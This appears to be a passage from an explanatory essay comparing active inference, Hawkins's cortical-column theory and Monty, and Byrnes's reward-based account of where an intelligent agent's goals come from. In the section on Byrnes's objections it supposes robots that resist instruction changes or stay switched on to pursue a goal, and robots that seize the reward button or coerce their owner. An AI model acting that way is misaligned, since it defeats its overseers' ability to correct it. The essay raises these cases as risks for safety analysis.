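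Suppose the monkey has no preference about which shelf holds the fruit, and can look for it in good light or in light so dim that its impression is a pure guess. Under either plan, it expects its impression to be "left" half the time and "right" half the time. This matches its lack of preference, so the risk is zero for both plans. The ambiguity is zero in good light and ln 2, or about 0.69, in dim light. The monkey therefore looks in good light, even though neither plan leads to an outcome it likes more.

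Sajid and colleagues tested this on a simulated frozen lake, a grid of nine squares. One of two squares holds a frisbee and the other has a hole in the ice, but the agent does not know at first which is which. An episode ends when the agent reaches either square, and it scores 100 for the frisbee. One version of the agent had no preferences. Curiosity still led it to explore, because reaching either square would reveal where the frisbee was, but it had no reason to avoid the hole. It ended up there as often as at the frisbee and scored about 50 on average. Once it had learned the layout, it had nothing left to find out, and Sajid and colleagues expect its behaviour to lose its purpose over time.

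With preferences, the agent scored 99.9 when the frisbee stayed in one place. A reinforcement learner that tracked its own uncertainty scored 99.8. When the experimenters swapped the frisbee and the hole several times, the active inference agent recovered after one episode and scored 98.9, while the reinforcement learner fell to 64.4. But the experimenters had given the active inference agent a model in which the frisbee could be in either of two places, so it only had to infer that a switch had happened. The reinforcement learner had no explicit representation of the two layouts and had to unlearn the old one. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that a better-designed reinforcement learner might do just as well. The experiment shows the advantage of a good world model more than any advantage of doing without reward.

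### Why proponents say that reward drops out

In the frozen lake, the agent observes its score just as it observes its position on the grid. It prefers some scores to others, but it could equally have preferred certain positions, or had no preference about the score at all. Sajid and colleagues conclude that a reward is just another observation. They describe how rewarding it is as "a feature of the creature seeing the observation", not of the environment. The same observation may be attractive to one animal and unpleasant to another, or to the same animal on another day.

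This is a fair objection to the textbook picture, in which the environment supplies a reward with each new situation. It is weaker against Byrnes, who also places the source of reward inside the animal.

Proponents also object that explanations in terms of reward are circular. Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value*, point out that a theorist may explain behaviour as maximising value, then define value as whatever the behaviour maximises. Sajid and colleagues give the example of explaining someone's trip to a café for coffee by saying that coffee is rewarding, when the evidence that it is rewarding is the trip itself.

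Friston and colleagues propose to define value without mentioning reward. The value of an observation is the logarithm of the probability that the agent's model m gives it:

V(o) = ln P(o | m)

In statistics, the evidence for a model is the probability that the model assigns to the data, so value is log evidence. In the sweater example, feeling warm has a value of −0.11 and feeling cold has −2.30. People who keep warm are gathering evidence for a model in which they are warm creatures.

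The charge of circularity is justified when a theorist infers the reward from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. But the same charge applies to a theorist who infers the agent's prior beliefs from its behaviour. Friston and colleagues try to avoid this by explaining the prior beliefs at a higher level. Learning shapes some of them over a lifetime, and natural selection may shape the model over generations by favouring the models that fit their environment best. A reward theorist can say much the same, as Keramati and Gutkin did when they treated the body's set points as tuned by evolution. Byrnes's theory also allows researchers to look for the circuits that compute reward without relying on the animal's behaviour.

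### Control without cost functions

Engineers who design control systems usually specify a goal with a cost function, which is a reward function with the sign reversed. Friston and colleagues summarise earlier work in which they replaced cost functions with prior beliefs.

One way is to start from the best policy for a task and turn it into a belief about how the world unfolds. The agent expects each situation to lead to the one the best policy would produce, and it acts to make its observations match this expectation. It then behaves just as it would if it were minimising the cost. But somebody has to find the best policy first, so the agent carries out a solution it did not have to work out.

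The other way is to give the agent only a belief about where it will end up. Friston and colleagues demonstrate this with the mountain car, a standard problem in control theory. A car has to park partway up one side of a valley, but its engine is too weak to drive straight there, so it must first go up the opposite slope and use the momentum from the descent. This is hard for an agent that judges each move by whether it gets closer to the goal.

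The experimenters divided the car's possible positions and velocities into 1,024 states and let the agent push the car at five levels, from hard left to hard right. They assumed the agent had already learned how the car moves. They gave it the belief that after sixteen steps the car would be at the parking place with zero velocity. The agent inferred from this belief which states would have to come before, and then which pushes would produce them. It drove away from the parking place, gained speed and came back to park. The program assigned no reward or penalty to the states along the way, and the agent did not have to learn the value of each state by trial and error.

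Friston and colleagues also argue that prior beliefs can describe behaviour that a value function cannot. An agent that always moves towards states of higher value can't keep going round in a circle, yet walking and handwriting involve repeated loops. This limits one way of using a value function. But a designer can also make reward depend on the move from one state to the next, and an agent rewarded for every clockwise step would go round for as long as it could.

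The mountain car shows that an agent can pursue a goal without a reward signal, but the experimenters still wrote the goal. They entered the belief about the parking place into the program as a list of probabilities. If they had given the bottom of the valley the highest probability, the same program with the same knowledge of the car would have tried to stop there.

### Where the preferences come from

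Proponents trace animals' preferences back to survival. A fish can't live out of water, so living fish are almost never on land. In the theory's terms, being out of water is therefore a surprising state for a fish. More generally, Pezzulo and colleagues say that every organism has to stay within the states characteristic of its kind. *Flexible intentions* describes the result as a self-fulfilling prophecy. The animal's bodily make-up determines which states it expects, and it acts to bring them about.

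The clearest cases are the body's set points. Sensing a body temperature of about 37 °C is better evidence that one is alive than sensing one far from that. *Losing Ourselves* traces the idea to control theory, in which a system acts to bring a variable back to its set point. *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* (Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston, 2015) extends it from regulating the body to behaviour in general. The paper uses one scheme to explain simple conditioned responses, habits and deliberate plans, and suggests that evolution may have built the more complex controllers on top of the simpler ones. For example, one level might regulate the body by sweating, while a higher level plans to buy water before a long run.

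These expectations have to persist even when observations contradict them. If a person whose temperature had dropped to 34 °C concluded that 34 °C was normal, the mismatch would disappear and they would have no reason to act. Pezzulo and colleagues say that a model can encode innate drives and goals as highly precise priors, which are beliefs held so confidently that a contrary observation hardly changes them. With such a prior, the person keeps expecting 37 °C and looks for a sweater. An ordinary belief, such as where the sweater is, should change as soon as the evidence does.

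So the theory needs two kinds of expectation that behave differently, although it represents both as probabilities. The fact that living fish are almost always in water does not by itself make a particular fish return to it. That fish needs an expectation in its own nervous system, and at birth it has had little chance to learn one. For the most basic needs, the obvious source is evolution acting through the genome, which is also where Byrnes says innate reward comes from.

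The problem that Byrnes described for reward then applies to expectations too. The genome can build in an expectation about temperature, because innate sensors detect it, but could not so easily build in one about having friends, which is a concept the animal has to learn. Proponents could suggest that an animal learns which social situations go with a well-regulated body, and comes to expect those too. That would closely resemble Byrnes's proposal that the striatum learns to link innate responses to new concepts.

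In their 2012 paper, Friston and colleagues also derived a preference that does not depend on the body. An agent expects its future states to leave it with little uncertainty, so it looks wherever it will learn most. They used this preference to simulate the rapid eye movements people make when scanning a scene. The preference for information explains why someone would look at a plate of food, but explaining why they would eat it requires an expectation about the body.

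### The dark-room objection

If animals act to avoid surprise, it seems that they should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, because nothing changes in it and they could predict all their sensory input perfectly. Real animals don't do this. In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), the psychologists Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone revived this objection and argued that it remains a serious difficulty for theories in which the brain's only aim is to minimise prediction error. Defenders published two replies the same year. In *Curious Inferences*, Anil Seth and colleagues emphasised that agents which minimise expected free energy seek out information. In *Controlled Optimism*, Sander Van de Cruys, Friston and Andy Clark emphasised that living things expect to fare well, and that a dark room would not meet this expectation.

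The formula for expected free energy shows how much each reply achieves. Suppose the monkey can enter either a lit storeroom, where it will see fruit on the left or right shelf, or a dark one, where it will see only blackness. In both rooms the state fully determines what the monkey sees, so the ambiguity is zero and the score is just the risk.

| What the monkey prefers to see | Does it know which shelf has the fruit? | G for the lit room | G for the dark room | Better plan |
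|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three sights equally | No | 0.41 | 1.10 | Lit room |
| All three sights equally | Yes | 1.10 | 1.10 | Neither |
| Blackness (0.98) | No | 3.91 | 0.02 | Dark room |
| Fruit on either shelf (0.49 each) | Yes | 0.71 | 3.91 | Lit room |

A monkey with no preference among the three sights still goes into the lit room if it doesn't know where the fruit is, because it will learn something there. Seth and colleagues are therefore right that an agent that minimises expected free energy doesn't simply look for the most predictable input. But once the monkey knows where the fruit is, the two rooms have the same score because it has nothing left to learn, like the agent without preferences on the frozen lake. A real environment would take much longer to explore fully, but curiosity still wouldn't favour food over anything equally informative.

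If the monkey strongly prefers blackness, it goes into the dark room even though it could learn something in the lit one, and if it strongly prefers to see fruit, it goes into the lit room even when it has nothing left to learn. With preferences this strong, C determines its choice whether or not it knows where the fruit is. A well-informed monkey stays out of the dark room for good because it does not expect to live in one.

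Defenders usually add that the monkey would get hungry in the dark. Hunger is surprising to a creature that expects its body to have enough food, so the monkey would leave to look for some. This is a good answer, but it works only if the monkey keeps expecting to be well fed however long it goes hungry. A monkey that revised this expectation to match its experience would eventually stop being surprised by hunger. The standard reply to the dark-room objection therefore relies on innate expectations that experience cannot easily change.

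A critic may say that this makes the theory too flexible, since one can explain any behaviour by choosing a suitable C. Physiologists can measure the set points for body temperature and blood sugar independently, so explanations based on them can be tested. But nobody has an independent measure of how much friendship or freedom a person innately expects. Reward theories have the same gap, because the innate drive behind a desire for freedom is just as unclear.

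### What a proponent would say to the four questions

Proponents of active inference would agree that an agent cannot get all of its goals from learning about the world. The agent without preferences learned the frozen lake well and still walked into the hole half the time. Proponents would say that the missing preferences describe what kind of creature the agent is. They would add that curiosity doesn't need to be specified this way, because it follows from the formula.

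The way the designer writes the model determines whether the goal can be separated from the agent's knowledge. On the frozen lake, Sajid and colleagues removed the agent's preferences by giving C the same value for every outcome, and left the rest of its model alone. The designer of the mountain car could likewise move the goal without changing the car's physics. But when Friston and colleagues turned the best policy into a belief about how the world unfolds, they combined goal and knowledge in a single set of probabilities. A designer who wanted a different goal would then have to change the agent's beliefs about what leads to what. A proponent might welcome this, since a central idea of the theory is that preferences are a special kind of belief.

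In active inference, the agent learns by adjusting its model to fit its observations, not by training on a scalar reward. It does assign each plan a single number, G, but it computes G from its own model before it acts, and uses it to choose among plans. Its builders could therefore leave out the reward signal that an actor-critic system depends on.

In these demonstrations, engineers did write the goal content. Sajid and colleagues set C to 4 for the frisbee and −4 for the hole, on a logarithmic scale where only the difference matters, so the agent expected the frisbee about 3,000 times more strongly than the hole. With these values, it reached the frisbee almost every time. They remark that this can be "regarded as a replacement for writing out an explicit reward function". A proponent would reply that an agent can also learn preferences from experience, so an engineer need not write them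 all.

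## Cortical-column theories, in which the neocortex has no goals of its own

Jeff Hawkins, who co-founded the research company Numenta, believes that the brain's model of the world contains no preferences, whereas active inference treats an agent's preferences as part of its model. He defines intelligence as the ability to learn such a model, and he thinks the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, does this learning. In his view, drives such as hunger and fear come from older structures beneath it. An engineer who copied only the neocortex would therefore get a machine with extensive knowledge of the world but no goals of its own.

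Byrnes says that Hawkins's writings helped lead him to his own division of the brain into two subsystems. But he and Hawkins disagree about whether a brain-like AI would be dangerous, mainly because of the part of the brain that Hawkins does not plan to copy.

### A complete model in every column

Hawkins builds on the work of the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who proposed that the neocortex consists of many copies of one small unit, the cortical column. The areas for vision, touch and language have very similar circuits, and Hawkins infers that they run the same learning algorithm on different inputs. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he adds that the human neocortex expanded within a few million years. That was probably too little time for a separate mechanism to evolve for each new human ability, but it was enough time for an existing mechanism to be copied.

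In the Thousand Brains theory, each cortical column is a complete modelling system. Hawkins describes columns this way in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Jeff Hawkins*, an interview about the book, and says a human neocortex has about 150,000 of them, stacked side by side like grains of rice.

A column may receive input from only one fingertip, but it can learn the shape of a whole cup because the finger moves. The column keeps track of where the finger is on the cup and stores what it feels at each place, using a coordinate system called a reference frame. The frame is fixed to the cup, not the hand, so the model still applies when someone turns the cup around. Hawkins compares this to an architect's computer model of a house, which can show the view from any position. He suggests that columns track locations with neurons similar to grid cells, which help track an animal's position in a room.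 He also thinks that people use reference frames for abstract subjects such as mathematics, which is a much more speculative claim.

The model also predicts what the finger will feel next. If someone twists a bottle cap and it only opens the other way, the surprise shows where the model was wrong. Hawkins says that the model uses prediction to correct itself, but that prediction is not its purpose. Friston's theory explains motivation through prediction, because an active inference agent also acts to make some of its predictions come true. Hawkins gives prediction no such role, so he needs another source of motivation.

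### Recognising a mug with two fingers

A person who touches an unseen object with one finger usually has to move the finger several times to recognise it, but a single grasp with several fingers may be enough. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) explains this using the example of two fingers on a coffee mug, one on the rim and the other on the handle.

Suppose each finger's column knows three objects: a mug, a tumbler and a large jug. It gives each object a score from −1 for the worst match to 1 for the best, and sends these scores to the other column as votes. Each column then adds the votes it receives to its own scores. In simplified form, the result is:

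| Possible object | Score from the finger on the rim | Score from the finger on the handle | Total after voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Tumbler | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Jug | −1 | 1 | 0 |

One finger touches a rim that could belong to the mug or the tumbler but is too narrow for the jug. Another touches a handle that could belong to the mug or the jug. Neither finger can identify the object alone, but only the mug matches what both fingers feel.

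The votes also include positions. If the object is a mug, its handle must be at a certain distance and direction from the part of the rim that the first finger is touching, so the vote for the mug counts only if the second finger is in the right place. Votes from two fingers on separate objects half a metre apart would not match a single mug. The votes leave out what each finger felt, so a column that learned about mugs by sight can also exchange votes with one that learned by touch.

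In these theories, cortical columns don't need a reward to learn. They learn what a mug is from touch, whether or not the person wants a drink.

### Why Hawkins thinks the model has no goals

In chapter 10 of *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins writes that the neocortex learns a model that "by itself has no goals or values". He compares the model to a map, which can help someone reach many places but has no desire to go to any of them.

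The best argument that the neocortex has no goals of its own is its uniformity. If one circuit can learn the texture of a cup, the layout of a town and the grammar of a language, it can hardly be specialised for food or social status, so something else has to make those matter more than other things. But uniformity does not rule out a goal that would be useful in every column, such as finding out more about whatever the column is sensing.

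Hawkins also points out that animals with very different levels of intelligence share the most basic drives. A hummingbird in his garden cares for its offspring, although it understands far less about the world than a person. He concludes that people want to live because evolution made them that way, not because they are intelligent. A machine could be intelligent, and in his view even conscious, without minding if someone switched it off.

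He uses an imaginary conversation to illustrate how the parts of the brain work together. The older parts report hunger, and the neocortex describes two routes to food, one of which crosses a field where tigers live. The neocortex does not treat either route as good or bad. The older parts associate tigers with danger and release stress hormones and other chemicals that make the neocortex drop the plan to cross the field. This is close to Byrnes's account, in which the cortex generates thoughts and innate circuits help determine which of them persist.

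### What a working machine would need besides a neocortex

Hawkins thinks an artificial neocortex would not be useful on its own. In the interview he calls it inert, like a map that nobody is using. In his view, a working machine would also need a physical or virtual body, goals, and safeguards against dangerous actions. A virtual body could be a program that explores the internet by following links.

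Hawkins expects engineers to supply the goals and safeguards. The builder of an intelligent car would have to tell it what matters in driving, because it would not work that out just by understanding the world. He compares the safeguards to the system in his own car that brakes before a collision even if his foot is on the accelerator.

In IEEE Spectrum's *What Intelligent Machines Need to Learn From the Neocortex*, Hawkins named three aspects of biological intelligence that were largely missing from the AI of the time: learning by rewiring, sparse representations and the use of movement to learn about the world. He left out motivation, which fits his view that it is not part of intelligence, but this also means his list does not cover everything a working machine would need.

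On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hawkins says that people could use AI to do great harm, and that nobody should ever build a machine that replicates itself. But he rejects the idea that an intelligent machine would develop its own goals and ignore its owners. He compares this to a computer adding a register (a small storage unit in its processor) to itself, which no software can do because the hardware's design does not allow it.

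The comparison works for the column's learning algorithm, which might well stay fixed, but it is less convincing for goals. People learn to want to get out of debt without any change to the basic circuits of the cortex. Learned goals are more like the programs that run on a computer, and Hawkins accepts that a computer's designer cannot predict what programs it will run.

### Monty and its goal states

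The Thousand Brains Project is developing an open-source system called Monty, named after Mountcastle. Monty has three kinds of component. Sensor modules turn raw input from a small patch of the world into a message that describes a feature and its pose (its location and orientation). Learning modules, the counterparts of cortical columns, use these messages to model and recognise objects. A motor system moves the sensors. All three use the same message format, so a builder can add more modules or connect them differently.

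A learning module starts with no objects in its memory, so it learns from scratch in Byrnes's sense. It stores each object as a set of points in three-dimensional space, with what the sensor detected at each point. If nothing in memory matches the current object, the module creates a new model, so it doesn't need labels.

Each learning module also contains a goal state generator. This may seem odd, because in the theory the system is built on, the neocortex has no goals of its own. A goal state is a message in the same format as an observation, but it specifies a pose for another module or the motor system to bring about, rather than the pose something is already in.

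A learning module can use goal states to tell similar objects apart. Suppose Monty is touching something that is probably a mug but might be a soup can. The module overlays its models of the two objects and finds the point on the mug that is furthest from any point on the can. Along the side, the two surfaces might be only a millimetre apart, while the outer edge of the handle might be four centimetres from the can. The module therefore sends the motor system a goal state that places the sensor where the handle should be. The motor system can move the sensor there without any information about mugs or cans.

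Similarly, the monkey in the previous section chose good light because it expected to learn more there. In active inference, this behaviour follows from the formula for expected free energy, whereas Monty's programmers wrote a procedure for it.

Goal states can also pass from one learning module to another. Clay and colleagues give the example of someone who wants more energy. A module that models ways to become more alert sets the goal of making coffee and passes it to a module that models the kitchen, which in turn uses one that models the coffee machine. The goals become simpler at each stage until the motor system can carry them out. The project was still building this hierarchy in December 2024.

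Most of the steps in the coffee example need only knowledge. A module that knows how kitchens and coffee machines work can break a goal into smaller ones without caring about coffee. But the wish for more energy has to come first, and Clay and colleagues call it an "innate requirement" without saying what would compute it. The neocortex in this theory can therefore produce goals of its own only in the sense that it works out the steps toward a goal that comes from elsewhere.

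*Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) tested how well Monty recognises household objects and identifies their orientation. It found that Monty could learn quickly and continually, and that voting between modules sped up recognition. These results support the idea that a system can learn useful models through movement and without reward. They provide much less evidence about how such a system would pursue goals in the world. In the 2024 version, the simulated objects did not move when Monty touched them.

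### What Monty's designers write by hand

Monty has no reward function, but its designers determine much of its behaviour. They wrote rules for following a curved edge, for reversing when the sensor slips off an object, and for scanning a new object in a spiral. They set how closely a feature must match and how confident a module must be before it settles on an answer. They also decided that an episode ends when Monty recognises the object, finds no match or runs out of time. Together these choices give Monty the purpose of finding out what it is sensing.

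Clay and colleagues see the rules as a starting point for learning, and do not intend to write one for every situation. They compare the rules to a baby's innate tendency to look at faces, which Byrnes thinks the brainstem produces. In *Two Subsystems*, he warns that without something like this tendency, a curious AGI might endlessly study the shapes of clouds. Monty's engineers have therefore already written a few simple counterparts to what Byrnes would put in a Steering Subsystem.

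Clay and colleagues say that future versions of Monty will "certainly" use reinforcement learning, among other techniques. Leadholm and colleagues say that their approach is compatible with reinforcement learning, and cite dopamine recordings by Schultz and colleagues as evidence that the brain uses it too. They leave combining the two to future research because they want Monty to learn general-purpose models first, even without reward. Neither paper explains what Monty's rewards would be.

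### Byrnes's objection that nobody plans to build a cortex alone

Byrnes agrees with Hawkins that a learned model has no goals by itself, but objects that "a cortex by itself was never the plan". Hawkins argues that the neocortex is harmless because it has no drives, yet he expects engineers to add them. The safety of the finished machine then depends on those drives, and Hawkins says little about how to design them.

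Hawkins's hopes for the technology make this a serious problem. He would like thousands of intelligent machines to go to Mars and build a habitat before people arrive. Byrnes imagines that one of them has to make oxygen, needs a gear for the equipment, and has no lubricant for the gear. The part of the machine that evaluates plans has to favour those that might produce a lubricant, although it doesn't know what a lubricant is. If it understood the world well enough to know, it would need a motivation of its own, and the designers would face the same problem again.

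Byrnes proposes that this part learn that a step is good when it leads to something already marked as good, much as the light gains value from the juice in the dopamine experiments. This would explain how the machine comes to value the lubricant. But a programmer would still have to write the code that makes it value the habitat, and Byrnes says nobody knows how to do this reliably.

Byrnes also rejects Hawkins's claim that a machine would ignore later instructions only if someone designed it to. Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, and its owner is about to ask for tea instead. The robot can predict that it will stop trying to fetch coffee once it hears the new request. It judges this prospect by its current goal, so it has a reason not to listen even though nobody programmed it to disobey.

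In *My "Thousand Brains" book review*, a discussion on Numenta's forum, one participant replied that the owner would reward the robot for following instructions, not for fetching coffee. Changing its instructions would then not threaten its goal. Byrnes agreed that this was a better goal and asked how anyone would give it to the robot. If the owner rewards the robot by pressing a button, the robot might learn to value the owner's approval. But it might instead value having the owner press the button, or the button being pressed at all, which would give it a reason to force the owner to press the button or to seize it.

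The same participant suggested that a machine running a company should have several sources of reward and punishment, such as the share price and the number of lawsuits. These are a forum member's views, not Hawkins's. Still, when Byrnes asked how to motivate a machine with an artificial neocortex, the forum member proposed a reward function.

### What Hawkins could reply

Hawkins could reply that Byrnes has misunderstood his claim. Hawkins accepts that engineers will have to supply goals and safeguards. He denies only that intelligence brings dangerous goals with it, and he is right that a better model of the world does not by itself create a desire to survive. But this does not answer the coffee example, because once a robot has the goal of getting coffee, it has a reason to stay switched on until it gets some, even though nobody gave it a desire to survive.

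Another possible reply is that only the people using the system would have goals. A second participant on the forum pictured an artificial piece of cortex that only makes predictions. Someone asks whether it will rain next month, gets an answer and decides what to do. Another participant doubted that the artificial cortex could answer without some kind of drive, because it would have no basis for choosing one output over another.

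That objection is too strong. Monty reports the most likely object at every step by following a fixed rule, which requires no reward. But answering a hard question may require a long search. Someone trying to prove a theorem has to decide which approach to try and when to give up. Byrnes suspects that people learn to make these decisions through reward, and that a system without it would be much less capable. Monty is too simple to show whether he is right. In any case, a machine that only answers questions could not build a habitat on Mars.

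### The charge that Hawkins contradicts himself

In chapter 16 of *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins identifies "we" with the intelligent model of ourselves in the neocortex. He says this model is trapped in a body largely controlled by "an ignorant brute, the old brain". The neocortex can imagine a better future, but the old brain could ruin it.

Byrnes thinks this contradicts chapter 10. If the neocortex's model has no goals or values, it cannot prefer a better future or want to escape from the old brain. He suspects that Hawkins was misled by the common intuition that motives we are proud of, such as curiosity about the universe, belong to the cortex, while hunger and sexual desire belong to the brainstem. Byrnes holds that every motive ultimately comes from the Steering Subsystem.

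Hawkins's best defence is that chapter 10 describes the neocortex "by itself", while chapter 16 describes a living person. A person's neocortex has been connected to older brain structures for years and has learned long-term goals with their help. Someone who refuses a second piece of cake may want to stay healthy or be admired, and that wish may depend on innate drives as much as the appetite for cake does. The conflict would then be between two results of the same drives, not between reason and the old brain.

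This removes the contradiction, but it requires accepting most of Byrnes's argument, including that the better future appeals to people because of drives the neocortex did not create. It also weakens Hawkins's case about risk. Hawkins approves of people using their intelligence to thwart the old brain, and Byrnes points out that an intelligent machine might likewise learn to thwart the motivation system its engineers built.

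### Whether a neocortex could run without the rest of the brain

Hawkins's terms "old brain" and "new brain" recall the triune brain theory of the 1960s and 1970s, in which evolution added a mammalian neocortex on top of a reptile's brain. Byrnes considers that theory thoroughly discredited. The earliest vertebrates already had a forerunner of the cortex about half a billion years ago, and the human cortex is an enlarged version of it. The telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum, makes up 87 per cent of the human brain by volume, but also 77 per cent of the brain in certain parrots and 45 per cent in crocodiles.

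The cortex sends signals to the striatum and the cerebellum, and both influence it in return through the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain. In Byrnes's account, the striatum helps to select thoughts as well as movements. A machine that copied the cortex without these loops might be able to recognise a mug but not follow a line of reasoning.

Clay and colleagues partly allow for this. They say much of the processing that turns goals into movements happens below the cortex, and Monty's motor system stands in for it. Hawkins could go further and add artificial versions of the striatum and cerebellum without giving up his main point, since these structures also learn and need not contain drives of their own. Byrnes draws a similar boundary, putting both structures in the Learning Subsystem.

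But if actor-critic theories are right, the striatum learns from a reward signal that comes from outside it. A fuller copy of the brain's learning machinery would then have an input for reward, and engineers would have to decide what to connect to it. The anatomical objection therefore doesn't undermine the distinction between knowledge and drives, but it does imply that a capable machine would be harder to build without a reward function.

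### How the theory answers the four questions

Hawkins's theory still requires a motivational component, although it does not describe one. He says that a working machine would need goals, and Clay and colleagues begin their coffee example with an innate requirement. Of the three families of theory, this one most clearly supports the claim that something other than learning about the world must specify the goals.

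The theory also makes a system's goals easy to separate from its model of the world. Monty could use the same model of a kitchen to make coffee or to pour it down the sink, and a builder could change the goal without changing the model. Goals and model are less separate during learning, because goals influence what a system explores, and it learns most about what it explores. A machine whose only goal was to make coffee might end up with a detailed model of the kitchen and a poor one of the garden.

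The theory does not require a scalar training signal. Monty learns its models without reward, and its goal states describe a target rather than an amount of success. Adding reinforcement learning, as planned, could introduce such a signal, but the signal would not come from the theory of the neocortex.

Hawkins says more directly than Byrnes's other rivals where an intelligent machine's goals would come from. He expects engineers to decide what the machine is for and to build that in, and Monty's designers have already written the rules that make it explore and identify objects. But he does not say what form the goals would take. An engineer could write a reward function, enter a target directly, or let the owner give instructions. The theory gives no reason to prefer any of these, and it does not explain how to make a machine follow an owner's instructions as the owner intended.

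## Is a prior preference a reward function by another name?

Hawkins leaves open what form an intelligent machine's goals would take. In active inference, they are a prior preference over outcomes, called C. If a formula can turn any reward function into a prior preference and back again, then a designer who fills in C has written a reward function in another notation, and much of Byrnes's conclusion applies to Friston's theory too.

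Da Costa and colleagues, who include Friston, give such a formula. They also prove under what conditions an agent using it chooses the same actions as one that maximises reward.

### The conversion formula

Suppose a reward function gives a number R(s) to each state s of the world. The formula turns these numbers into a preference:

C(s) = exp(βR(s)) / Z, or C(s) ∝ exp(βR(s)) for short

Z is the sum of exp(βR(s)) over all states, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The positive number β controls how strongly the agent prefers states with a high reward. One extra unit of reward multiplies a state's preferred probability by about 2.7 if β is 1, and by about 148 if β is 5. When β is close to zero, the agent has almost no preference. As β grows without limit, C puts all its probability on the states with the highest reward. (The rule for choosing plans in the section on active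 inference used a different β, and there a lower value made the agent more decisive.)

Taking logarithms gives the conversion in the other direction:

βR(s) = ln C(s) + ln Z

Any preference that assigns every state a nonzero probability therefore defines a reward function, apart from a constant added to every state's reward, which doesn't change their ranking. In the sweater example, C assigned a probability of 0.9 to feeling warm and 0.1 to feeling cold. If β is 1, this is equivalent to making the reward for warmth ln 9, or about 2.2, higher than the reward for cold.

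The formula also covers rewards that depend on how the agent reached a state, such as a reward for each clockwise step around a circle. Da Costa and colleagues point out that one can treat the previous state and action as part of the current state.

### Two plans for keeping warm

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 2 when warm, 1 when mild and 0 when cold. Plan A always leaves the agent warm. Plan B leaves it warm 70 per cent of the time, mild 25 per cent and cold 5 per cent. Plan A's average reward is 2 and plan B's is 1.65, so a reward maximiser chooses A.

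An active inference agent chooses the plan with the lower expected free energy, G. If it can observe directly how warm it is, G is simply the distance between the outcomes it predicts and the outcomes it prefers. The result depends on β:

| β | Preferred probability of warm, mild and cold | G for plan A | G for plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.41 | 0.01 | B |
| 2.13 | 0.883, 0.105, 0.012 | 0.12 | 0.12 | Either |
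| 5 | 0.993, 0.007, 0.00005 | 0.01 | 1.01 | A |

When β is 1, the agent chooses B even though A earns more reward. It prefers to be warm about two-thirds of the time, and B comes very close to that, while A makes it warm too often. When β is 5, the agent prefers to be warm almost always, so it chooses A.

Substituting the conversion formula into the definition of G explains the switch:

G = ln Z − (β × expected reward + H)

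H is the entropy, or spread, of the outcomes the agent predicts. Since ln Z is the same for every plan, the agent chooses the plan for which β times the expected reward, plus the entropy, is highest. Plan A has only one possible outcome, so its entropy is zero, while B's is about 0.75. A's expected reward is 0.35 higher than B's, so the agent chooses A only if 0.35β is more than 0.75, which requires β to be above about 2.1.

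So the active inference agent in this example is a reward maximiser with a bonus for varied outcomes. Its designer still has to supply R and β, or a C that contains both. Reinforcement-learning researchers already use objectives of this type. Da Costa and colleagues describe maximum-entropy reinforcement learning as one of the approaches closest to active inference, and mention Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that maximises both reward and entropy. They say the main difference is that active inference agents also avoid ambiguous observations.

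Designers of an active inference agent also have to choose β. Doubling every reward doesn't change how a reward maximiser behaves, but for an active inference agent it has the same effect as doubling β. With β at 1, the agent in the example would still choose B if its designers doubled the rewards, but would switch to A if they tripled them.

### What Da Costa and colleagues prove

Da Costa and colleagues prove that the disagreement between the two agents always disappears in the limit as β goes to infinity, where any sequence of actions that minimises expected free energy also maximises expected reward. If several sequences earn the same maximum reward, the agent that minimises expected free energy chooses one that leads to the most varied future states.

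But an agent can often earn more reward by deciding later than by fixing its sequence of actions in advance. Suppose a person can follow plan B or walk to a landing between two rooms. The heating switches between the rooms at random, so one is warm and the other cold. On the landing, the person can feel which door is warm. The reward depends only on the final temperature.

The standard form of active inference compares fixed sequences of actions, such as "go to the landing, then left" and "go to the landing, then right". Each ends in the warm room half the time, for an average reward of 1, so if β is large, the agent chooses plan B, which earns 1.65. But a person who went to the landing would feel the doors, enter the warm room and earn 2. The standard scheme is therefore guaranteed to maximise reward only when the agent plans one step ahead.

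A recursive version, sophisticated inference, solves this problem. The agent works out what it would do in each situation at the last step, uses that to choose what to do at the step before, and so on back to the present. In the example, it would foresee entering whichever room turns out to be warm, so it would go to the landing. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, as β grows without limit, this scheme maximises reward over any finite number of steps. In that limit it coincides with backward induction, a method Ernst Zermelo developed in 1913 to study chess.

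These proofs assume that the agent already knows the reward function and how its actions change the world, and that it infers the state of the world exactly. Practical versions of sophisticated inference only approximate this, so they may earn less reward. The proofs also describe how an agent chooses once it has this knowledge. They do not imply that it learned anything from a reward signal, which is how agents learn in actor-critic theories.

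Da Costa and colleagues add that people do not behave like pure reward maximisers. In experiments, people explore at random and deliberately, and they like to keep their options open. This is evidence against the simplest reward theories, but not against Byrnes's, because he expects innate drives to include curiosity.

### Where the translation is incomplete

Sajid and colleagues accept that one can read a reward function as the logarithm of a prior preference, but they stress that matching a distribution, as the agent does when it chooses plan B, differs from maximising reward. They also mention a reinforcement-learning algorithm that matches a target distribution in a similar way, so this difference does not neatly separate the two fields.

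When an agent matches a distribution, its choices can depend on how its designer lists the possible outcomes. Suppose β is 2.5 in the example above, so the agent chooses plan A. If the designer replaces "mild" with "mild and dry" and "mild and humid", each with a reward of 1 and equally likely under plan B, the entropy of plan B rises from about 0.75 to 0.92 and the agent switches to B. A reward maximiser's choice would stay the same, because B earns the same reward as before. The designer of an active inference agent therefore has to choose the list of outcomes with care, as well as R and β.

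Translating a prior preference into a reward function leaves out more when the agent cannot observe the state of the world directly. Expected free energy then also includes what the agent expects to learn, which depends on what it already believes. The monkey in the storeroom learns something by looking at the shelves only if it does not yet know where the fruit is, although the shelves and the light are the same either way. A reward function that depends only on the state of the world has to give that look the same value in both cases.

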